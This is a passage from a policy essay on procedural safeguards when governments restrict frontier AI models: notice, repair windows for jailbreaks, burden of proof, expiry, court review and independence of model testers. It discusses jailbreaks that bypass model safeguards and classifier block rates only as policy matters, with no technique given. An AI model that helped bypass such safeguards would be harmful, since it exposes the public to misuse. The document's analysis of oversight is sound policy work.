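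British courts use closed hearings in some security cases. A special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the excluded party's interests, can challenge the secret evidence but usually can't discuss it with that party. In 2009 the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts, must be told enough of the case against them to give their advocates effective instructions. By that standard, a government would have to tell a developer more than that its model had passed a classified threshold. It might be enough to disclose that the model had taken over a simulated corporate network without help, and how many attempts it needed.

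A cleared lawyer alone would probably miss the sort of mistake that Michael made about how Claude works, so the company would also need a cleared engineer. Officials who dislike a company may also dislike its lawyers, and the executive branch controls security clearances. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at Perkins Coie, a firm that had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. A judge struck the order down two months later, but an AI company with a model offline could not wait that long for a lawyer. Courts could reduce this risk by keeping a list of lawyers and engineers who already have clearances.

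### A chance to reply or repair the fault

The right to reply protects a company mostly against officials' honest mistakes, while the right to repair a fault also protects it against an official with a grudge, who would have to explain why they rejected a repair that works.

Maldonado suggests handling jailbreaks the way software companies already handle flaws. Officials would describe a jailbreak to the developer in confidence, give it a fixed period to patch its safeguards and check the patch, and take further action only if the patch failed. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles many such reports for ordinary software, usually allows 45 days before it publishes a flaw. A developer that runs a model on its own servers may need much less time, because it can change its safeguards for every user at once.

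Officials also have to say in advance what counts as repaired. Suppose a repair like Anthropic's new classifier blocks 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 100 independent ones. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The company might ban the attacker's account well before the hundredth attempt, and a single success might yield nothing useful. But if officials write only "fix the flaw" in the notice, they can truthfully call the same repair a failure for one company and a success for another.

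Maldonado also wants Congress to set up a standard system for rating jailbreaks, like the one security researchers use for software flaws. That would make it harder to call a jailbreak severe because of which company's model it affects.

### The written decision and the burden of proof

After the company has replied, officials should have to write down what they found, how they answered the company's points and why a milder measure would not be enough. An official acting out of spite could still write such a document, but would have to justify the measure by pointing to a danger. Emil Michael, now vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* A company's failure to cooperate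 does not show that a danger exists, though it may make one harder to deal with.

The decision should also address whether similar models are already available. Maldonado proposes that officials show, before restricting an American model that runs on its maker's servers, that open-weight or foreign systems don't already offer the same capability. Otherwise, she argues, the restriction would bring no security gain and would push users towards models that no US authority can patch or switch off.

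In June, Anthropic could have cited Kimi K2.7's success at finding the same vulnerabilities, while officials could have cited the stronger abilities that Fable 5's safeguards restricted. So the decision would need to define the capability before comparing models. Her test is also poorly suited to detecting favouritism, because a favoured company is likely to be another American developer with a closed model. To detect such favouritism, officials would have to list the domestic models they tested and explain why any that crossed the same threshold stayed on sale.

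The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes that the government bear this burden throughout, and that no restriction continue without an independently validated finding and a written determination. This seems right, because no safeguard works every time, so a company that had to prove its model safe would always fail.

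The company has most of the relevant information, including the logs that show whether anyone has used the bypass. It should have to hand over this information quickly, and if it refuses, a judge should be free to assume that the information is unfavorable to the company. The government's burden of proof can grow with time. On the first day, one reproducible demonstration might justify a temporary order, but by the fourth week officials ought to have a second team's results.

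### A remedy no wider than the risk

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, proposes a scale of responses:

| What the review finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who want to misuse the model | Release on conditions, narrower access, more logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required repairs |
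| An acute national security threat | An emergency order, classified review, other departments involved |

Anthropic would have put the June bypass in the top row of the scale, while officials would probably have put it in the third or fourth. The scale would not have settled that disagreement, but it would have made it less important, because even the third row calls for controlled access, which Lutnick allowed for Mythos 5 two weeks later. Maldonado similarly argues that the settlement itself proves narrower options existed.

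This kind of rule limits how much an official can hurt a company whose model has a real flaw. That matters because a developer's models will nearly always have some flaw. Such a rule would have required Lutnick to explain why a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards justified cutting off Mythos 5 as well.

### Expiry, Congress and repeated renewals

The Atlantic Council has proposed an emergency standard under which the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before ordering a company to suspend public access to a model already on the market. The commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers would receive the finding within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The proposal borrows from sanctions and foreign-investment laws, which already require written findings and reports to Congress.

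Notice to the committees would help prevent secret restrictions, because members of the opposing party would learn about each one within two days. They might have to keep the details secret, but they could ask why a rival company's model was still available.

The word "ongoing" makes the standard too narrow. In June nobody had shown publicly that an attacker had used the bypass, so officials who applied the standard strictly would have had to wait for an attack. "Broad harm that is under way or likely within days" would be a better test, though officials could more easily interpret it too broadly.

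Automatic expiry helps keep a restriction from outlasting its reason. A 30-day limit alone would not have ended the Fable 5 shutdown sooner, because the order would have run until 12 July and Anthropic got the model back on 1 July. But a company that knows when its model will return has less reason to accept demands unrelated to safety.

The Atlantic Council's standard covers only orders to suspend a deployed model, so it would not have covered the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 or the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. The Center for American Progress wants broader coverage. It accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict models, but asks for mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override "regardless of the authority used". Officials then could not avoid the safeguards by choosing a different statute.

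Courts can examine one company's case closely, while Congress can look at a pattern across several. But Congress has limited power to override a restriction, because since *INS v. Chadha* (1983) it cannot cancel executive action by a vote of one or both chambers alone. It must pass a law, which the President can veto. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Congress would have more control if long restrictions expired unless both chambers approved them, because the President would then need their votes.

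Officials could defeat an expiry rule by repeatedly renewing the order. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. Requiring new evidence for each renewal helps only if there are limits on how officials search for it. If each test has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, officials who run 22 independent tests in a month have about a 90% chance of getting at least one false alarm that they could use to justify a renewal.

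The requirement can also fail in the other direction. If a company does nothing about a dangerous flaw, there may be nothing new to find after 30 days, though the danger remains. A better rule would require a fresh test, under a protocol fixed in advance, that shows the flaw is still there. With one such test per renewal and the same error rate, a harmless model would have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing three times in a row.

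Officials can get around an expiry date by letting an order lapse and issuing a slightly different one the next day, or by applying the old finding to the company's next model. Congress could require that any new order based on substantially the same facts count as a renewal. It could also cap the total duration, including renewals, at, say, 90 days, after which only a judge could extend the restriction.

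### Prompt appeal

A right of appeal does little good if the ruling comes after the damage. Suppose again that a company has a 60% chance of winning and could settle in 19 days. When a loss meant waiting 200 days, the expected delay from suing was about 96 days. If a judge had to rule within 14 days and the order expired after 30, the expected delay would be 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 30, or about 20 days. The company could then refuse unreasonable terms with almost no extra delay, provided that officials did not renew the order.

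Officials can also avoid a ruling by withdrawing the restriction, which is how Legion's suit over the June order ended. The government did something similar in a long fight over export controls on files for 3D-printed guns. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), the judge held a hearing on an injunction on 14 May 2021. Before he could rule, the government told him the claims were moot because the State Department no longer regulated the export of those files.

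A court will sometimes continue with a case after a restriction has ended if officials could easily impose it again. Congress could make court review more reliable by letting companies claim compensation for an unlawful restriction, since a court can still decide a claim for money once the restriction is over. But officials who feared large payouts might hesitate to restrict a dangerous model, so Congress might limit compensation to cases where officials acted in bad faith or ignored procedure.

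### The First Amendment route

If releasing a model counts as speech, the Constitution may already entitle its developer to a prompt appeal, even under the export-control statute, where Congress removed most ordinary review.

The leading case is about film censorship. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that the film would have passed but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and set out what a censorship scheme must include:

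- The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it.
- Any ban before the judge rules must be brief and do no more than preserve the existing situation.
- The court must decide promptly.

In a 1971 case about obscene photographs seized by customs officers, the Court applied these principles by giving the government 14 days to start court proceedings and 60 more to finish them.

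The government's duty to go to court would help an AI company most. Companies settle because suing is slow and risky. Under *Freedman*, the government has to bring the case, so a judge would examine every restriction officials wanted to keep. In a 1990 case about licences for adult businesses, some justices dropped this duty because they thought a business whose licence was at stake had every incentive to sue. Anthropic's decision to negotiate in June suggests this incentive can be weaker than they assumed.

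*Freedman* protects an AI developer only if its product is speech, and courts have not settled whether it is. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the First Amendment protects a model's outputs because Americans have a right to receive information from any source and because developers make expressive choices when they pick training data and design guardrails. A Lawfare article goes further and treats language models themselves as close to "pure speech" because they model expressive activity.

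Others distinguish a model's outputs from its weights. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) compares weights with source code, which people use to express ideas, and concludes that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues similarly that a limit on sharing dangerous weights targets what they do, not what they express.

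An AI agent that hacks a network is also doing more than talking. *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, by the free-speech group FIRE, discusses David O'Brien, who burned his draft card in 1966 to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government had punished him for destroying the card, not for his message. FIRE warns that AI systems can be hard to classify as speech or conduct because the same system can switch between communicating and acting.

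On this reasoning, the speech argument is weakest against the cyber tests in Executive Order 14409, which measure what a model can do to a computer. It would be far stronger if officials held back a model because they disliked its answers about politics. The Cato Institute fears that a future administration will use its powers against a company it considers "too woke" or accuses of spreading misinformation, and *Freedman* would be most useful in such a case.

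In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) applies these rules to a licensing system for AI. Mark expects courts to treat a model's text as its user's amplified speech but to see the weights as more like object code. Requiring agency approval before release would then be a prior restraint, and it would need clear standards, quick decisions, access to a judge and a burden of proof on the government.

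An exception covers rules that apply regardless of content, and the Supreme Court applied it in 2002 to permits for large gatherings in Chicago's parks. A neutral safety test might qualify, but officials who look for particular text, such as instructions for a biological weapon, are arguably regulating content. Mark thinks courts could still uphold a narrow rule of that kind, because the Supreme Court has accepted speech limits aimed at terrorism without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark advises assuming strong protection from the outset to avoid litigation later. The group that supervised the paper describes it as a starting point.

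Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, similarly wants First Amendment protections in any system that licenses model weights, though Vagle finds it unclear whether weights are speech. In an excerpt in Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update*, Vagle argues that both sides should fear a court fight. If the government lost, it could not regulate the release of weights in the near term, and Congress might lose the energy to write a law that would survive in court. If the government won, officials could restrict models with few checks.

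There is a strong case for including the safeguards before courts decide whether models are speech. A law that has them stands a better chance of surviving if courts decide that models are speech. If courts decide otherwise, the safeguards will only have slowed the government somewhat and taken some of its lawyers' time, and companies will still have a fair procedure.

### The objection of speed

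Officials would object that hearings take too long, because a bypass can spread online within hours and a company might use every procedural step to keep its model on sale. This is a good reason to let officials act first in an emergency and hear the company afterwards, as 41 U.S.C. 4713 already allows.

Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, then a temporary order, independent validation and a written determination within 30 days. The order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. Testing a new model properly takes months, but Rasser points out that an emergency review only has to check one specific claim, and testers can compare that claim with results they already hold from before the release. This would have been feasible for Fable 5, which government testers had examined before its launch, but much harder for a model they had never seen. Three days is too long to leave the worst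 flaws open, so officials should be able to issue the temporary order sooner if they write down why.

Suppose outside researchers report at 9 am that they have bypassed the safeguards of a widely used model and got it to write working attacks on hospital networks. The days in this timeline count from the order:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| First 3 hours | Officials send the company a one-page notice with the prompts |
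| Hours 3 to 12 | The company and government testers try to reproduce the bypass; the company blocks requests to write attack code |
| Hour 12 | If the block fails, officials write a finding and issue a temporary order |
| Day 2 | Congressional committees receive the finding |
| Day 3 | Testers confirm the finding, or officials narrow or lift the order |
| Days 4 to 10 | The company sees the test record, with cleared experts for any secret part, then replies and submits a repair |
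| Days 8 to 13 | A second team tests the repair and runs the same tests on rival models |
| Day 14 | A judge decides whether the order can continue |
| Day 21 | Officials issue a written decision |
| Day 30 | The order expires unless a fresh test shows that the flaw remains |

None of the steps in the first 12 hours requires a hearing. In June, officials had about a day between Amazon's warning and Lutnick's letter, which was enough time for all of these steps.

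Delay can be expensive for everyone. Suppose the company earns $10 million a day from the model, and a shutdown would cost its customers another $10 million a day. If the finding is right, leaving the model fully online carries a 2% daily chance of an attack that does $2 billion of damage, or $40 million a day on average. If officials are 70% sure of the finding, they should expect $28 million of damage a day if they do nothing. Blocking only requests for attack code would cost $2 million a day and prevent 90% of the damage.

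| Response | Cost of the restriction over 30 days | Expected damage over 30 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $840 million | $840 million |
| Shut the model down | $600 million | $0 | $600 million |
| Block attack code only | $60 million | $84 million | $144 million |

A shutdown is better than doing nothing, but the narrow block is much better than either. If the second team's results lower officials' confidence from 70% to 30%, the expected damage from leaving the model fully online falls to $12 million a day. A shutdown costing $20 million a day would then do more harm than good, even if it was justified when ordered.

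The 12 hours of checking cost about $14 million in expected damage. If there is a 30% chance that the report is wrong, and a mistaken shutdown would last the full 30 days, a reliable check saves an average of $180 million by preventing that shutdown. But if an attack would do 100 times as much damage, 12 hours of checking would cost $1.4 billion, and officials should restrict the model first and check afterwards.

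These figures leave out losses that are hard to price. Maldonado cites British lawmakers as saying that hospitals and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Legion told the court that losing access was making it less viable as a business. Maldonado also warns that companies may report fewer flaws if they find that disclosing them leads to a shutdown.

If the company's own block works by hour 12, officials don't issue an order and the later steps don't begin. Officials should still file the notice and the test results so that others can check whether the next company with a similar flaw gets the same 12 hours to fix it.

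## Separating those who test from those who punish

A written finding is useful to a judge only if the testers were free to report what they found. Officials might press them to make a disfavoured company's model look dangerous or a favoured one's look safe. A softened finding is probably harder to catch than an exaggerated one. A company that loses its model will complain and perhaps sue, but a company whose bad result was toned down has reason to keep quiet, and its rivals may never learn of it.

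Governments often deal with both dangers by making sure that the people who gather the evidence don't decide the punishment. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and fines the airlines. Other agencies manage without this separation. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points to the agency that crash-tests cars, which also sets national safety standards. But that agency publishes its crash data, so a carmaker could show that the agency had been harder on one company's cars. Outsiders can't do this with secret AI tests, so the testers' independence matters more.

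### CAISI in late 2026

The Commerce Department already formally separates testing from restriction. CAISI tests models but cannot restrict them. BIS has that power, and testing is not its main job. But both agencies answer to the Commerce Secretary, so in June 2026 Secretary Lutnick oversaw both the testers who had examined Fable 5 and the officials who restricted it.

CAISI is also poorly funded. According to the Associated Press, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026), a Lawfare article, puts the cost of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that price, CAISI's entire budget would pay for about ten engineers and leave nothing for computing.

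The White House forced out Collin Burns in April. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director of the centre since then. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They did not describe any altered findings. But informal reporting is hard to oversee, because an aide can suggest a change to a draft by phone and leave no record.

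In October Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after his preferred term for AI. It answers to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The Associated Press did not say which office CAISI's staff report to, so it is unclear whether the force supervises them.

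The force's four leaders hold a good deal of power over AI companies and the people who test their models:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which decides which models are covered.
- Emil Michael wrote the Pentagon memo that justified blacklisting Anthropic.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies for deceiving customers.
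- Scott Kupor runs the office that oversees the rules for hiring and firing federal employees.

This means the people coordinating AI policy could both influence a finding and act on it, though it doesn't show that the force has interfered with a test. Clayton has said the force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and recommend a role for the government. Its charter also covers how officials could better respond to incidents under "existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Those authorities include the export controls that Lutnick used in June.

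Some people think closeness to the President would help CAISI by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because officials can easily ignore a small office inside a standards agency. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, wrote in June that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Mythos, and could not even talk to other agencies. Before shutting down Fable 5, officials might at least have heard from people who knew its safeguards well if the testers had been able to speak directly to the White House.

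Testers can brief the President without letting his aides edit their findings. They could send each finished finding to the White House and the congressional committees at the same time, and log who asked for changes.

### The Plan B case

A well-documented dispute over political pressure on reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concerned Plan B, an emergency contraceptive. The drug can reduce the risk of pregnancy by up to 89%, according to Judge Edward Korman in *Tummino v. Torti* (2009). In 2003 its maker asked the FDA to allow sales without a prescription. Outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour, but the FDA refused in May 2004.

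The GAO found the refusal unusual. The heads of the two offices that had reviewed the application would not sign the decision because they disagreed with it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA’s Actions on Pill Faulted*. Steven Galson, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, told investigators that he was "90% sure" in January 2004 that he would refuse, although the scientific review continued until April. California Healthline's *FDA Rejection of Plan B ‘Unusual,’ GAO Report Says* adds that managers had told review staff early on that the decision would be made at a higher level. Galson based the refusal on the cognitive development of young adolescents, and acknowledged that this reason was unprecedented for this kind of application. The FDA disputed the GAO's account of when he decided, how novel his reason was and how unusual the senior managers' involvement had been.

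Campaigners for wider access to the emergency contraceptive Plan B sued the FDA in January 2005. In 2006 the agency allowed sales without a prescription, but only to adults. Federal judge Edward Korman ruled for the campaigners in March 2009. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Tummino v. von Eschenbach* quotes his finding that the FDA had "acted in bad faith and in response to political pressure". He gave the agency 30 days to extend sales to 17-year-olds and told it to reconsider, without political interference, whether to give younger girls access.

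In December 2011 a Democratic administration interfered too. The FDA's scientists were ready to approve a newer version of the drug for all ages, but President Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled them. Korman criticised this as an "election-year decision" but accepted that he had no jurisdiction over it, according to FDA Law Blog's *Federal Court Orders FDA to Approve OTC Emergency Contraception Without Restrictions* (2013). He could rule only on a related petition that the FDA had denied, and in April 2013 he used it to order an end to the restrictions. Later that year he noted that the effort to sell these drugs over the counter had taken more than 12 years.

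Korman could detect the pressure because the FDA's reviewers had written their reviews before Galson announced his decision, the office heads had refused to sign it, and the FDA had a long history of similar applications to compare it with. An AI tester would leave such evidence only if the rules required a signed finding and let colleagues record their dissent.

The campaigners had good evidence but still waited four years for their first ruling. Ball points out that developers recover a large part of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, so a victory that slow would be worth little to an AI company. The claim that succeeded here was that the agency had acted arbitrarily, and a company restricted by an export-control letter could not bring it. The case is also an imperfect parallel because the politics concerned the drug, and nobody seems to have had a grudge against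 its maker.

Sebelius at least overruled the scientists openly. How much risk the public should accept is partly a political question, and an elected government may have good reason to disagree with its experts. An official who overrules them should sign the decision and leave their finding as written.

### Who would control the tester

Reformers have suggested three main ways to protect testers: requiring a written finding from CAISI before BIS can act, licensing private auditors, and setting up a commission whose members serve fixed terms. The commission could be part of the government or a private body under government supervision.

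| Design | Who appoints the testers | Who pays | Who accredits them | Who can dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI tests, BIS restricts | Commerce Department | Congress | Nobody | Commerce Department, in practice the White House |
| Licensed private auditors | The developer chooses a licensed firm | The developer | A Commerce Department official | The developer, by hiring another firm, or the official, by revoking the licence |
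| Government commission | The President, usually with the Senate's consent | Congress | Nobody | The President |
| Supervised private board | The existing board, subject to a government veto | A levy on computing providers | Nobody, but an agency approves the board's rules and budget | Only the board |

### A CAISI finding before BIS can act

The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI conduct safety reviews, that CISA provide information about threats, and that BIS restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. It prefers CAISI to the NSA as the main tester because testing by a standards body under public agreements is more transparent than classified testing.

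Had this rule applied in June, Lutnick would have needed CAISI to state in writing that Fable 5 was too dangerous to leave online. If CAISI's researchers thought as highly of the model's safeguards as Anthropic says, they might have refused or supported a narrower action.

But Lutnick would still have been in charge of CAISI. A secretary who wants a particular finding can replace the acting director with someone who will sign it. Career staff are harder to replace, so the rule would work better if the people who ran the tests had to sign the finding. Moving CAISI out of the department that runs export controls would be better still, although the President would remain in charge of both.

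The rule also does little to stop favouritism. If CAISI found a favoured company's model dangerous, BIS could ignore the finding. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring BIS to explain to the committees within a few days why it had not acted. An administration could also shield every developer from restrictions by underfunding CAISI, because BIS could not restrict anything without a finding. The Atlantic Council accepts that CAISI would need to expand before taking on this role.

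### Private auditors

Ball would give much of the work to private organisations. In his June essay, *What Should Be Done*, he proposes that auditors check whether developers follow their own published safety frameworks, which describe how they will test models and control risks. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the essay, and he is affiliated with Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, but he presented the proposal as his own.

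He argues that private auditors could pay technical experts far more than the government can, buy computing power quickly and invent new methods, such as continuous audits done partly by AI. Foreign governments might also trust private auditors more than a US agency. A federal agency or a council of appointed officials would license the auditors. The government could require developers to get certified, or it could offer certified developers protection from some lawsuits or access to federal contracts. Security agencies would still test for the threats they understand best, such as foreign hackers trying to break into the laboratories.

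Auditing of this kind is still immature. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous checks that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditors. The Associated Press notes that the leading companies can currently limit outside evaluators' access or stop using those evaluators.

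Auditing each company against its own framework makes it harder for officials to write a rule aimed at one company. But it is unfair to developers that commit to more, because they have more commitments they could fail to meet. Suppose one company commits to 50 safety measures and carries out 45, while its rival commits to 10 and carries out all of them. The first company fails its audit and the second passes, although the first has done far more.

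Ball accepts that it is legitimate to worry about checking companies against their own plans. He answers that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, that the companies are best placed to try, and that auditors working inside them would learn enough to improve the standards within a few years. This is a reasonable case for starting with the companies' own plans, but officials should be wary of using audit results to compare companies until the standards converge.

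The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, goes further than Ball's starting point. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check that they had followed their own frameworks. The largest would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework itself was good enough. That organization would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not quietly get the report rewritten after submission.

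The developer would still choose and pay the auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives auditors a financial reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this for the yearly audits by forbidding the developer and auditor to have a financial interest in each other and by barring payments that depend on the result. But an auditor can still worry that the developer won't hire it again.

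Suppose an auditor has a contract worth $100 million over several years, and a harsh report would create a 30% chance of losing it. A harsh report then costs the auditor $30 million on average. Suppose too that the auditor's licence is worth $200 million, and that a lenient report creates a 5% chance of losing it because someone later discovers the problem. A lenient report costs only $10 million on average, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient. It would have a reason to be strict only if the chance of losing the licence rose above 15%.

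An official could exploit the same calculation without changing any test results himself. He could hint that a lenient report on a disfavoured company would endanger the auditor's licence. If the auditor then believed the chance of losing it was 20%, leniency would cost $40 million and the harsh report would become the cheaper choice.

Under the bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would grant and revoke auditors' licences. Some grounds for revocation require judgement, such as a finding that new technology has made an auditor's methods obsolete. The same official could order an extra assessment of any of the largest developers at any time, if he judged it necessary to check earlier findings or monitor a change in risk. These powers have a legitimate purpose. Fathom welcomes the power to revoke licences because it lets the government remove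 auditors whose work fails in practice. But the bill requires auditors to be independent only of the AI industry, not of the officials who license them, and the yearly GAO report on their independence would also cover only their ties to the industry.

Several changes would make both kinds of pressure harder to apply. The government could assign auditors at random from the licensed pool and pay them from a fund that every developer contributes to. A bipartisan panel could decide whether to revoke an auditor's licence, and the auditor could appeal to a court. Random assignment might send a cyber specialist to judge biological risks, so the pool would need to be divided by subject, and there may be too few good auditors for that.

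AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a danger would have to pay for the damage, and one that exaggerated it could lose the developer to a cheaper rival. Officials would have less influence over the result. However, insurers have little experience with AI disasters to base prices on, and the worst ones could cost more than any insurer could pay.

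The Atlantic Council's proposal would put CAISI between officials and a restriction, but the FRONTIER Act would not give auditors that role. An auditor would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, though the Secretary could also act without a referral. He would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need her agreement. This power would help in an emergency the auditors had missed, but an honest auditor could not stop an unjustified order.

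### A commission with fixed terms

Congress used to protect regulators by putting them under a commission whose members served staggered terms. The FTC has five members with seven-year terms, and the law allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired its two Democratic members anyway, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

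Six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the restriction on removing members of the Federal Trade Commission was unconstitutional. They reasoned that executive power belongs to the President, so he must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it for him. On the same day, the Court upheld protection from removal for governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AI commission would have no such tradition to rely on.

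The ruling may leave room for a body that only tests. The justices did not rule out protection for an agency that exercises "no part of the executive power", and they declined to define that power completely. They treated making binding rules, deciding cases and suing in the government's name as executive. A commission that tested models by agreement and published the results would do none of these.

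That argument gets weaker as the commission's findings gain legal force. If developers had to submit models, or if BIS could act only on the commission's finding, a court might decide that the commissioners were helping to execute the law against private companies. Congress may therefore have to choose between testers whom the President cannot dismiss and testers whose findings bind officials. The Court also left unclear how far its reasoning applies to civil servants, so career testers may have less protection than they do now.

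Congress can still use voting rules, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. Suppose a commission has five seats, three of them held by the President's party, and needs four votes for an adverse finding. The President's allies would need at least one vote from the other party, and if he fired both of its members, the remaining three could not make an adverse finding. The law would have to require four votes regardless of vacancies, because three loyal members could meet a requirement for four-fifths of those in office. This rule protects a disfavoured company but also helps a favoured one, since the President could fire enough members to prevent any finding against it.

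Thomas tries to avoid the removal problem by putting the board outside the government. He bases it on FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Treasury Secretary Bessent has reportedly helped develop a similar plan for AI. In Thomas's version, board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three seats. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, and the government supervisor could veto the choice.

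Developers could not threaten to withdraw the board's money, because it would come from a levy on computing providers, within limits set by law. Developers would elect the industry members together, which would make it harder for one company to push through rules that hurt its rivals, though several could still work together against another. Thomas sees members' desire to have their rivals scrutinised as an advantage, but it could also lead them to exaggerate a rival's flaws, and the independent majority would have to stop them.

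His board would also both test and punish. One group would design the tests, and another would carry out audits and bring cases. Appeals would go to the board, then the supervisor and then a federal court. This separation is weaker than the Atlantic Council's, since both groups would work for the same organisation.

The board would not be free of the President either, because courts require a government agency to approve a private body's rules before they bind anyone, and the President could dismiss the heads of that agency. Some courts have indicated that the agency must also be able to change the rules. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the agency could do so, and require public comment and reasons. Courts might also treat the board as part of the government. Congress set up the board that oversees company auditors as a private nonprofit in 2002, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated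 it as a government body and struck down part of its members' protection from removal. Thomas's board would have a better argument that it is private, because officials could veto its members but would appoint only the first group.

### When disclosure leads to punishment

The Atlantic Council warns that developers may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they share can trigger enforcement. The Council's own proposal would make this worse in one respect. Every restriction by BIS would begin with a CAISI finding, so CAISI could no longer present itself as a partner without power over developers.

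Suppose a developer discovers a way past its own model's safeguards, and a shutdown would cost it $300 million. If it tells the government, it faces a 20% chance of a shutdown, for an expected cost of $60 million. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that someone else reports the flaw, and officials would then order a shutdown half the time, for an expected cost of $15 million. A developer that cared only about money would say nothing, even though the public would be safer if it reported the flaw.

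Officials could change this by promising leniency. If reporting the flaw carried less than a 5% chance of a shutdown, the company would expect to lose less by reporting it than by hiding it. Officials could instead fine companies for hiding flaws, but if a hidden flaw had only a 10% chance of being discovered, the fine would have to exceed $450 million to deter them. A fine that large would also be tempting to misuse against a disfavoured company, because officials could accuse it of having known about a flaw it had missed.

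Aviation offers a precedent for leniency. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator, the FAA, generally can't use them to penalise pilots unless a report concerns an accident or a crime. Removing names would not hide an AI developer's identity, because there are so few developers and their models are so distinctive. A rule for AI would therefore have to protect the company directly, for instance by preventing officials from punishing it for a flaw it reported promptly and fixed on time.

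The Atlantic Council also suggests that the trigger for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer. If CAISI tested every model above a certain level of capability, a developer that shared its own test results would not face more reviews than one that kept them to itself. The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest developers by giving auditors a right of access to their staff, systems and unredacted records. These developers could then no longer protect themselves by refusing to cooperate, though they could still avoid writing down what they suspected.

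CAISI could also have one team give developers private feedback on early versions of their models and another run the formal tests that could lead to a restriction. The feedback team would need permission to break confidentiality if it learned of an imminent danger. Officials should define that exception narrowly and in advance, because developers would otherwise have to assume that anything they told the team could reach BIS.

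## What legislation would bind: bills in Congress and the EU AI Act

A Commerce Secretary could promise that nothing developers tell CAISI's testers in confidence will reach BIS, but the next Secretary could drop that promise. Only Congress can make a rule that binds later officials. It could deny the executive any power to hold back models, grant a narrow power with limits, or do nothing and let officials improvise with older laws, as they did in 2026.

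### The case against any approval power

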